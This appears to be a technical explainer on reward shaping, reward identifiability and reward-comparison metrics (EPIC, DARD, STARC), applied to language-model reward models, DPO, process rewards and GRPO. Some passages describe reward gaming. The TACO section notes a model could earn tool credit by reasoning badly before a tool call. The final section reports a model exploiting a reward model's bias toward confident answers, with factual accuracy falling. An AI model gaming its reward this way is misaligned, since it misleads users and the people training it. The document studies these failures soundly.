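Bayesian methods make the assumption explicit by giving each reward function a prior probability. Rawat and Rust trace the approach to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), whose program sampled reward functions from their probability distribution given the data. More data cannot correct the prior's choice of potential, because any observed behaviour is equally probable under two reward functions related by shaping. If one was ten times as likely as the other before the data, it is still ten times as likely after a million demonstrations.

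Suppose an observer of the four-state example starts with an independent normal distribution for each reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited data on a soft-optimal agent determine only the curl. The means move to the divergence-free rewards, 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, because this prior gives higher probability to rewards with a smaller sum of squares. The standard deviation of the reward for B→D falls only from 1 to 0.95, and its true value, 4, is still about four standard deviations from the mean.

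A different prior would give a different answer. One early method chooses the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust mention a result of Ramachandran and Amir that this method corresponds to a prior favouring sparse rewards, so its users were making an assumption about the reward even if they didn't intend to.

### A second discount factor

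The rules for choosing a potential give different predictions about an agent with another discount factor. This table shows how much better left is than right under five reward functions, all of which fit the original behaviour. "Anchored" sets the rewards for A→C, B→D and C→D to 0, and "state-only" sets R(A) and R(C) to 0.

| Reward function | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
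| Original | 0, 1, 4, 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Advantage form | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence-free | 0.4, −0.4, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Anchored | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State-only | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

Because the predictions differ, watching a more patient agent with the same rewards provides evidence about the potential. With β = 1, a soft-optimal agent's log-odds of going left at A equal the margin. At γ = 0.5 they are 1, and at γ = 0.9 they are 2.6, so the agent goes left 73 and 93 per cent of the time. This gives two equations:

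[R(A→B) − R(A→C)] + 0.5 × [R(B→D) − R(C→D)] = 1

[R(A→B) − R(A→C)] + 0.9 × [R(B→D) − R(C→D)] = 2.6

Subtracting the first from the second gives R(B→D) − R(C→D) = 1.6/0.4 = 4, so R(A→B) − R(A→C) = −1. The observer now knows that going right has the higher immediate reward and that the agent goes left for the later reward, which the observer could not have learned from behaviour at one discount factor.

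Two numbers remain free, because we can add any amount to both steps out of A, and any amount to both steps into D, without changing any choice at either discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two discount factors can determine the rewards of a soft-optimal agent up to a single constant, but only in a richer problem than our example. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential at the first discount factor and another at the second can change the reward in the same way. In our example, any potential with Φ(B) = Φ(C) has such a counterpart, which accounts for the two free numbers.

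An extra option can remove much of this freedom. Suppose the agent can also go straight from A to D for a reward of 0. The log-odds of left against straight are 2 at γ = 0.5 and 3.6 at γ = 0.9, so R(B→D) = (3.6 − 2)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 4. The log-odds of right against straight are 1 at both values of γ, so R(C→D) = 0. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to the reward for every step out of A. No choice could reveal this constant because the agent never decides whether to enter A.

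A deadline can have a similar effect. With one step left, the agent at A compares only the immediate rewards, and its log-odds of going left are −1. With two steps left and γ = 0.5, the log-odds are 1. If the rewards are constant over time, these two observations determine the same differences as the two discount factors did. Cao and colleagues also give exact conditions for recovering constant rewards in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

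Comparing experiments with different discount factors requires that the agent have the same rewards in both and that its choices reveal the size of the margins. A perfectly optimal agent goes left at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so the second experiment adds little information. The discount factors must also be far enough apart. An error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate of R(B→D) − R(C→D) by 0.25 if the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, but by 10 if they are 0.5 and 0.51.

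The calculation also assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors. An experimenter could vary the discount factor directly by changing the chance that the task ends after each step, since an agent treats that chance as a form of discounting.

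### New transition probabilities

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward up to a constant. Their result applies to rewards r(s,a), which depend only on the state and action. For these rewards, a potential that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment can change it in another.

To see how this works, attach the original rewards to actions: 0 for left, 1 for right, 4 for the action at B and 0 for the action at C. Then swap the outcomes of the actions at A, so that left leads to C and right leads to B. Left is now worth 0 and right is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the log-odds of going left change from 1 to −3. The two observations give

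[r(left) − r(right)] + 0.5 × [r(B) − r(C)] = 1

[r(left) − r(right)] − 0.5 × [r(B) − r(C)] = −3.

The solution is again −1 for the difference at A and 4 for the difference between B and C.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues (2022) that a learned reward can transfer to new environments even if the data do not fully determine it. The proof requires the transition matrices of the observed environments to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

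If rewards are instead defined on transitions, R(s,a,s'), changing the transition probabilities alone cannot reveal the potential, however many environments we try. In the swapped environment, going right would then be better by 1, so the log-odds of going left would be −1, which we could have predicted from the curl.

An observer who wrongly assumed that the rewards belonged to actions would infer from log-odds of 1 and −1 that left and right have equal rewards and that the action at B has a reward 2 higher than the one at C. The true differences are −1 and 4. Watching the agent at γ = 0.9 in the original environment would expose the mistake, because the inferred rewards predict log-odds of 1.8 and the agent's would be 2.6.

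## How can two learned rewards be compared without the potential getting in the way?

The most direct way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other and measure the difference. In the four-state example, the original rewards are 0, 1, 4 and 0 and the shifted ones are 0, −3, 4 and 8. The squared-error distance between them, √(4² + 8²), is about 8.9, although both make the same choices optimal. Suppose a program instead learns the rewards 0, 3, 4 and 0. These "reversed rewards" differ from the original only in the reward for A→C, so the distance is 2. But going right now returns 3 and going left returns 2, so an agent trained on them goes the wrong way.

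Researchers often avoid this problem by training an agent on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that a bad score may only mean that the training failed. A good score can also mislead. Suppose a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first, then Z, then Y. The agent still goes to X, so the mistake appears only when X is no longer available.

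### Remove the potential, fix the scale, then measure

Three methods compare rewards without training an agent. Each converts both reward functions to a standard form that shaping cannot change, adjusts for their scale, and then measures how far apart they are.

The divergence-free form can serve as the standard form. The original and shifted rewards both become 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, and the reversed rewards become −0.4, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each set by its length, √0.4, removes the scale. The distance from the original is then 0 for the shifted rewards and 2, the largest possible, for the reversed ones. Converting to the standard form keeps only the curl, and dividing by the length keeps only the curl's sign, so no distance between 0 and 2 can occur in this example. Larger problems have more invariant numbers and give intermediate distances.

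A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole trajectories under the two rewards. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, this correlation can change under shaping if starting states vary. Gleave and colleagues also tried searching for the potential that brings two rewards closest together. On a task where a point moves along a line, the search took 31 hours and still put two equivalent rewards 0.58 apart.

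### EPIC: averaging over all states

Gleave and colleagues call their own method Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It needs a distribution over states and one over actions, which the user chooses. The standard form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action.

To see why the potential cancels, write m(s) for the average reward for leaving s, over random actions and next states. The formula becomes

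R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γ × (average of m).

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. The term γm(s') therefore changes by γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s'), and the term −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γΦ̄. Adding these to the shaped reward cancels Φ(s') and Φ(s), leaving γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄. The last term changes by γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄, which cancels this remainder.

EPIC then draws transitions from a "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the rewards need no separate adjustment for it.

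Because S and S' are independent, EPIC evaluates rewards for moves that cannot happen. In the four-state example, only five of the 16 ordered pairs of states are possible moves. Suppose all states are equally likely in the averages, rewards depend only on the two states, and the original reward is 0 for every impossible move. The coverage distribution gives equal weight to the four moves in the example.

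If we apply the shaping formula to all 16 pairs, the shifted rewards are at distance 0 from the original, as they should be. But a program that learned the shifted rewards from experience would have no data on impossible moves. If it assigned them 0, its rewards would be at distance 0.72 from the original, about the same as for two unrelated rewards. The reversed rewards, also with 0 for impossible moves, are at a distance of only 0.28.

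### What EPIC guarantees

A small EPIC distance limits the regret from using the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ and we judge it by R₁, Gleave and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K depends on the coverage distribution. It has to be large enough that K times the probability of each transition is at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time step. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, as long as K is large enough for them.

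The bound is loose. If all rewards have the same magnitude r, regret cannot exceed 2r/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC also measures regret against the wrong standard, the size of the rewards. A regret of 1 is a small loss if the returns of the best and worst policies differ by 1,000, and a total loss if they differ by 1. Reward size does not distinguish these cases, because large rewards may have no effect on any choice. For example, adding 100 to the reward for the impossible move from D to A, in both the original and the reversed rewards, lowers the EPIC distance from 0.28 to 0.05 because the shared 100 dominates the correlation. The agent still goes left under one reward and right under the other, which is the largest disagreement possible here. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs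 exist in every environment, with EPIC distances as close to 0 as we like. EPIC therefore gives no bound on worst-case regret as a share of the range of possible returns.

A large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large regret either. Suppose one action in state X earns 1 if the agent stays in X and 0.1 if it moves to Y, and nothing else earns anything. Swapping the two numbers gives a second reward at a positive EPIC distance from the first. But under both rewards, a policy's return depends only on how often it takes this action in X, and taking it more often is always better, so the ranking of policies is the same for any transition probabilities.

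### DARD: using the transitions that can happen

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, designed a method for rewards learned from data, which can be arbitrarily wrong about events that never occur. A reward model for a home robot, for instance, has never seen the robot teleport across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) requires a model of the environment and uses the standard form

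R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S″) − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S″)].

Here S' is a state that a random action could reach from s, and S″ is one that a random action could reach from s'. The rest of the method is the same as in EPIC.

The potential cancels on average whatever model supplies the next states, so an error in the model cannot make two rewards related by shaping look different. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first reward. It adds γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s'), Φ(s) − γΦ(S') and γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S″) to the three terms in the average. On average, these four additions sum to zero.

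In the four-state example, the standard form is half the curl for A→B, minus half the curl for A→C, and zero for the steps into D. The original and shifted rewards both give 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, while the reversed rewards give −0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The original rewards are therefore at distance 0 from the shifted rewards and distance 1 from the reversed rewards, regardless of the rewards assigned to impossible moves.

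This works because B and C lead to the same state. In general, the last term pairs a state reachable from s with one reachable from s', and there may be no action that leads from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state loop in which two reward functions agree on every possible transition, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. They also note that the standard form is not always a shaped version of the original reward, and that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD.

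### STARC: removing redistribution as well

EPIC and DARD are designed to remove only shaping and scaling. In a known environment, next-state redistribution also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), whose standard forms remove both shaping and redistribution. The simplest is

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

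where the average is over the next states that action a can lead to, and V is the value function, under R, of some fixed policy. This is the advantage of action a under that policy. A policy that picks actions at random will do, and an ordinary learning program can estimate its values. The policy has to be the same for both rewards. Using each reward's own best policy would also remove the potential, but the standard form would no longer be a linear function of the reward, which the theorems require.

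With a coin toss at A, the original and shifted rewards both become 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The next step is to divide each reward by its norm, which can be any standard measure of a vector's length, and the last is to measure the distance between the two normalized rewards. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards, and let range₁ be the difference in J₁ between the best and worst policies. For a given environment and STARC distance d, there are positive constants U and L such that:

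- whenever J₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d;
- for some such pair of policies, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d.

The upper bound holds because two standardised rewards that are close give every policy nearly the same return. If no policy's returns under the two rewards differ by more than x, a policy that is better than another under one reward can be worse than it by at most 2x under the other.

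For the lower bound, we can write a policy's expected return as a sum over transitions, where each term is the transition's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of these counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some change of policy leaves the expected return unchanged under one and lowers it under the other, and the loss grows with the angle between the directions.

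These bounds cover every pair of policies, including ones far from optimal. In the example with a third action, left, right and straight return 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a learned reward gives 2, 1.9 and 0. It ranks the three actions correctly, so an agent that fully optimises it loses nothing. But under the learned reward, always going right has the same return as going left with probability 0.95 and straight otherwise. The true returns are 1 and 1.9, so switching from the mixture to always going right loses 0.9, or 45 per cent of the range. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

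Any two distances that satisfy both bounds are equivalent, meaning each is at most a constant times the other. If d₁ has lower constant L₁ and d₂ has upper constant U₂, then L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case regret as a share of the range, which is at most U₂d₂. Hence d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and the same argument works with the two distances exchanged. Any distance that satisfies both bounds is therefore equivalent to STARC. The constants can still be large, so equivalent distances may perform quite differently in practice.

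### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards, using randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward and measured its regret under the other, as a share of the range. The table shows the correlation between distance and regret. "Squared" and "absolute" describe the norm used both to fix the scale and to measure the distance, and "best" is the highest correlation among the norms tested.

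| Standard form | Squared | Absolute | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| EPIC | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DARD | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Fixed-policy values, removing shaping only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| STARC, removing redistribution too | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Removing the potential accounts for most of the improvement. STARC does better than EPIC and DARD with either ordinary norm, but the best result came from a distance that does not remove redistribution. Its norm weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions get zero weight, which may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. The choice of norm also matters within the STARC family, where correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

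These rewards were random, not learned. In a second test, Skalse and colleagues compared hand-made rewards for Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The estimated distances ranked the rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and its shaped version was 0.90, when it should have been 0. Sampling noise probably caused most of this, because every error adds to the estimated distance. Such an estimate can rank several candidates but cannot show that two rewards are equivalent.

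### Tests on learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on four reward models for a maze in which a ball must get around a wall. They computed the distances using a mixture of random and expert behaviour, then trained new agents on each model, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward model | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
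|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Trained on reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC distinguished the good models from the bad ones in both mazes. The agents that had learned alongside the two adversarial models did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so their behaviour there would not have shown that the models were bad.

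The result depends on which transitions the comparison covers. Gleave and colleagues built a "mirage" reward that matched the true one except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when measured on expert behaviour alone, which never went near the spot, and 0.40 when measured on the mixture. Agents trained on the mirage reward scored −30.4.

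Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC failed on learned rewards. In their version of Reacher, agents trained on a model fitted to reward labels scored 82, the same as with the true reward, while those trained on a preference model scored 33. Computed from random behaviour, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the preference model (0.165) than for the label-fitted model (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the label-fitted model, though the gap was small for such a large difference in performance.

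In a second task, where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, EPIC gave a distance of 0.69 to a model that trained agents at least as well as the true reward did, while DARD gave it 0.03. To check the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another model on shuffled data that included impossible transitions. Its EPIC distance was only 0.01, which supports their explanation that EPIC fails when it evaluates a model on transitions unlike those the model was trained on.

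DARD has its own weakness when time steps are very short. On the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used, it gave a model trained on reward labels a distance of 0.195, while EPIC gave 0.015. Time steps in that maze are so short that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, so subtracting their rewards from one another, as DARD does, leaves mostly noise. Making the steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

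### One environment or many

Whether to use the transition probabilities depends on where the reward will be used. EPIC ignores them, so it can detect differences that don't show up in the current environment. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, one of them makes it worth taking a longer route away from a cliff. EPIC puts the two rewards 0.27 apart, while a test in the grid without slipping could not distinguish them. However, EPIC also counts differences that would not show up in any realistic environment, and a learned reward may contain many of these.

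DARD and STARC mostly or entirely avoid that drawback, but each result applies to only one environment. In the slipping example, the STARC distance between the original and redistributed rewards is zero on the drier floor and the largest possible on the wetter one. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the agent will act, which works if the designer can sample from that environment in advance.

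None of the three distances accounts for a change in the discount factor γ, because every standard form depends on γ. All three also need a second reward to compare with the learned one, and the true reward is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data. If many of them are close together, they are more likely to be right, although they could share a mistake.

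## What does this mean for the reward models of language models?

Developers use reward models to train language models for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as helpfulness. A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers usually train it on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons, and this number can differ from prompt to prompt.

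### Why comparisons leave each prompt's level open

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a score r(x,y) that makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ over y₂) = logistic(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

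The reward model of a language model is the partial-return model with whole answers in place of fragments. If we add any function c(x) of the prompt to the scores, both scores in a pair change by the same amount. Their difference stays the same, and so does the likelihood of every choice, so collecting more of these comparisons cannot determine c(x).

Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward is potential-based shaping in a one-step problem, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The prompt x is the starting state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends in a state with potential zero. The shaping term is γ × 0 − Φ(x), so c(x) = −Φ(x). Comparing trajectories from different starting states would reveal differences in potential, but both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so c(x) cancels.

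The next stage trains the language model to get high scores without moving far from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model before this training. The objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) leaves this policy unchanged, just as shaping leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. (Here β is the weight of the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formula for a soft-optimal policy.)

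### An example with two prompts

Suppose two reward models score a better and a worse answer to each of two prompts. The second model's scores are 2 lower than the first's on prompt 1 and 2 higher on prompt 2.

| Reward model | Prompt 1, better | Prompt 1, worse | Prompt 2, better | Prompt 2, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both models predict that people choose the better answer 88 per cent of the time on prompt 1 and 73 per cent on prompt 2. If β = 1 and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy also gives the better answers with probabilities 0.88 and 0.73. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt is also the same under both models.

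Other common uses of the scores give different results:

- A rule that rejects answers with scores below zero removes the worse answer to prompt 2 under the first model, and the worse answer to prompt 1 under the second.
- Keeping the two highest scores out of four keeps both answers to prompt 1 under the first model and both answers to prompt 2 under the second.
- Suppose a language model always gives the better answer. If the share of prompt 1 in a test set falls from 80 to 20 per cent, its average score falls from 2.5 to 1.0 under the first model and rises from 1.3 to 2.2 under the second.

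Two language models can still be compared by their average scores on the same prompts, since c(x) shifts both averages equally. For thresholds, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that turns scores into probabilities. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effect on behaviour, instead of treating a raw score as an absolute utility.

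Unlike the shift, the scale of the scores affects the best policy when β is fixed. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling them would raise the probability of the better answer to prompt 1 from 0.88 to 0.98. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

### Direct preference optimisation

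Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the free shift to avoid training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy to get

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so we can drop it without changing any comparison. Dropping it is a form of gauge fixing, because exactly one choice of c(x) makes Z(x) equal to 1. In the example, both reward models then give rewards of 0.57 and −1.43 on prompt 1, and 0.38 and −0.62 on prompt 2. Developers can then put the log ratio into the Bradley–Terry model in place of r and fit the policy directly to people's choices.

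The zero point of this reward is still a convention. When Z(x) = 1, at least one possible answer to every prompt scores zero or more, even if all the answers are bad. The average log ratio under the reference model starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why the implicit rewards of preferred answers can fall during DPO training, which had puzzled practitioners. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so the average over those answers then has to fall, which doesn't mean that the answers are getting worse.

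### Credit for individual tokens

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The 2024 paper therefore treats each partial answer as a state and the next token as an action. There is no discounting, and finished answers have a potential of zero. Shaping adds Φ(next partial answer) − Φ(current partial answer) to the reward for each token, so the potential can be chosen freely for every partial answer as well as every prompt.

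The earlier formula for a soft-optimal agent's log probabilities becomes

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s),

where s is the partial answer, a is the next token and s' is the partial answer with that token added. V includes the KL penalty. The log ratio for a token is again the original reward shaped with Φ = V. Added up over a whole answer, the log ratios equal the total reward minus V at the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward, provided that people compare finished answers to the same prompt.

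Comparisons of finished answers can't show how much reward each token gets. If two token-level rewards give every finished answer the same total, they differ only by potential-based shaping. The potential Φ(s) is the second reward's total over the tokens written so far, minus the first reward's. For example, a reward given entirely on the last token and one given partly at the first mistake can fit the same comparisons equally well.

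The log ratios can still be informative. In a summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The log ratios of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the tokens containing the two errors. This is a single example, but it shows what token credit can mean. A log ratio measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of a token at that point in the answer, and this measure does not depend on the potential.

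### Process rewards

A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as a line of a mathematical argument. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL (2026)* describes several ways to obtain one. Early methods used human or AI feedback on each step. Later ones use log probabilities from a model trained on final outcomes, or estimate the chance of eventual success after each step.

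Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem at the start, 0.8 after its first step and 0.1 after its second, and then gives a wrong answer. If each step's credit is the change in the chance of success, the credits are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to −0.5, the final reward minus the chance at the start. The credits for a successful answer to the same problem would add up to 0.5, so the two totals differ by 1, just as the original rewards do.

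When only the final answer earns a reward, this change in the chance of success is the step's advantage, so it depends on which model finishes the answer but not on the potential. If a stronger model could usually recover from the second step, the chance of success might fall only from 0.8 to 0.7, and the step's credit would be −0.1. The claim that a step was a mistake is therefore incomplete without a stated policy for the rest of the answer.

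Other potentials divide the credit differently. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean (2026)* considers potentials of the form f(V(s)), where f is any increasing function. With f(V) = V, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 earns the same credit as a rise from 0.5 to 0.8. With the natural logarithm, the first earns 1.39 and the second 0.47. Both choices preserve the best policy if the final potential is zero, so preserving it is no reason to prefer one account of which step mattered more. The paper uses the construction only as a guide to what good credit should look like, because its agents don't have access to the true V.

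Some process rewards leave a nonzero final potential. *Linking Process to Outcome (2025)* estimates the probability that the reasoning has not yet gone wrong and derives step rewards from it. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole answer is correct. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning (2026)*, the shaping rewards add up to a learned bonus for the finished response. Both totals depend on how a learned model scores the final answer. If that score is wrong, adding the total to the true reward can change which answer is best, as in Grześ's example of two goals.

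Assigning credit for tool use raises a similar problem. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can run code to crop or enlarge an image. The model answers once before the tool call and once after, and each answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The credit for the call is the second score minus the first, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2.

This credit looks like a difference in potential, but the telescoping sum is incomplete because the method subtracts the earlier answer's score without having added it as a reward for the reasoning that led there. A model could therefore earn more tool credit by reasoning badly before the call and then correcting itself. Feng and colleagues also normalise this credit separately and switch it off when it is negative, moving the method further from shaping. The trained model still averaged 68.1 per cent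 on 12 benchmarks, against 63.7 for the best earlier model of its type, so the incentive did not prevent it from learning to use the tool well.

### Group-normalised training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer the advantage

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Adding c(x) changes every reward for a prompt and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any positive factor that multiplies all of the prompt's rewards. In the two-prompt example, a group with one better and one worse answer gets advantages of 1 and −1 on both prompts, although the margin is 2 on the first and only 1 on the second. GRPO therefore removes the difference in margin between the prompts, which shaping would preserve.

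If every answer in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 7-billion-parameter model initially got no reward on 42 per cent of prompts in one set of mathematics problems and 79 per cent in a harder set. Their method uses a process reward model only when every sampled answer is wrong. For each step, it sums the scores from that step to the end of the answer, then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 12 per cent for this model and 20 per cent for a smaller one.

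Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all of a prompt's totals, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They argue that this removes one way for a model to raise its process scores without improving its answers. The proof does not cover shaping over partial answers, which changes the total from each step by −Φ(s). Since Φ(s) can differ between steps, subtracting one mean for the whole group doesn't remove it. Adding a constant to every step's score also changes the advantages, because the totals from earlier steps include more scores.

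### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers sometimes need to compare answers to different prompts, for example when they choose the best 30 per cent of a large dataset for training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models do this on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. Answers selected using the raw scores of six reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give 2.83.

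They then subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers. This preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt, but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt-level part of the scores was therefore useful, even for the three models trained only on comparisons. Comparisons don't determine c(x). Because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, it may still carry some information about quality from one prompt to another, but the comparison loss doesn't guarantee this.

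Ratings can supply the information that comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on groups of rated answers. The first learned each prompt's correct average rating, the second learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences within each prompt. With the larger of two networks, the first version selected answers rated 0.11 points higher than the second version's and 0.12 higher than the third's. But the third version was the most accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3 for the first, so a standard benchmark of such comparisons would have ranked it above the version that selected the highest-rated answers. Using ratings this way also assumes that a rating of 3 means the same thing on different prompts.

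Another way to compare answers across prompts is to score them all under the same prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) want a model to give equally good answers when two prompts, x and x', differ only in the race or gender of the person they concern. Comparing the average score under x with the average under x' is unreliable because c(x) and c(x') can differ. They instead rewrite the answers to x' to refer to the person in x, score both sets under x, and then repeat the comparison under x'. Each comparison uses only one prompt, so any shift attached to that prompt cancels.

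GRPO alone does not solve this problem. It cancels a reward shift shared by all answers to a prompt, but a reward model may also score a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for another. Those differences between answers remain after normalisation, so the language model can learn to treat the two groups differently.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores than their quality deserves. A developer can subtract a penalty for length. Because answers to the same prompt differ in length, the penalty is not a prompt-level shift, and it changes the best policy, as intended. But it may also lead the language model to exploit another fault in the reward model, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

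They demonstrated it by training a language model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a separate reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment used only one language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

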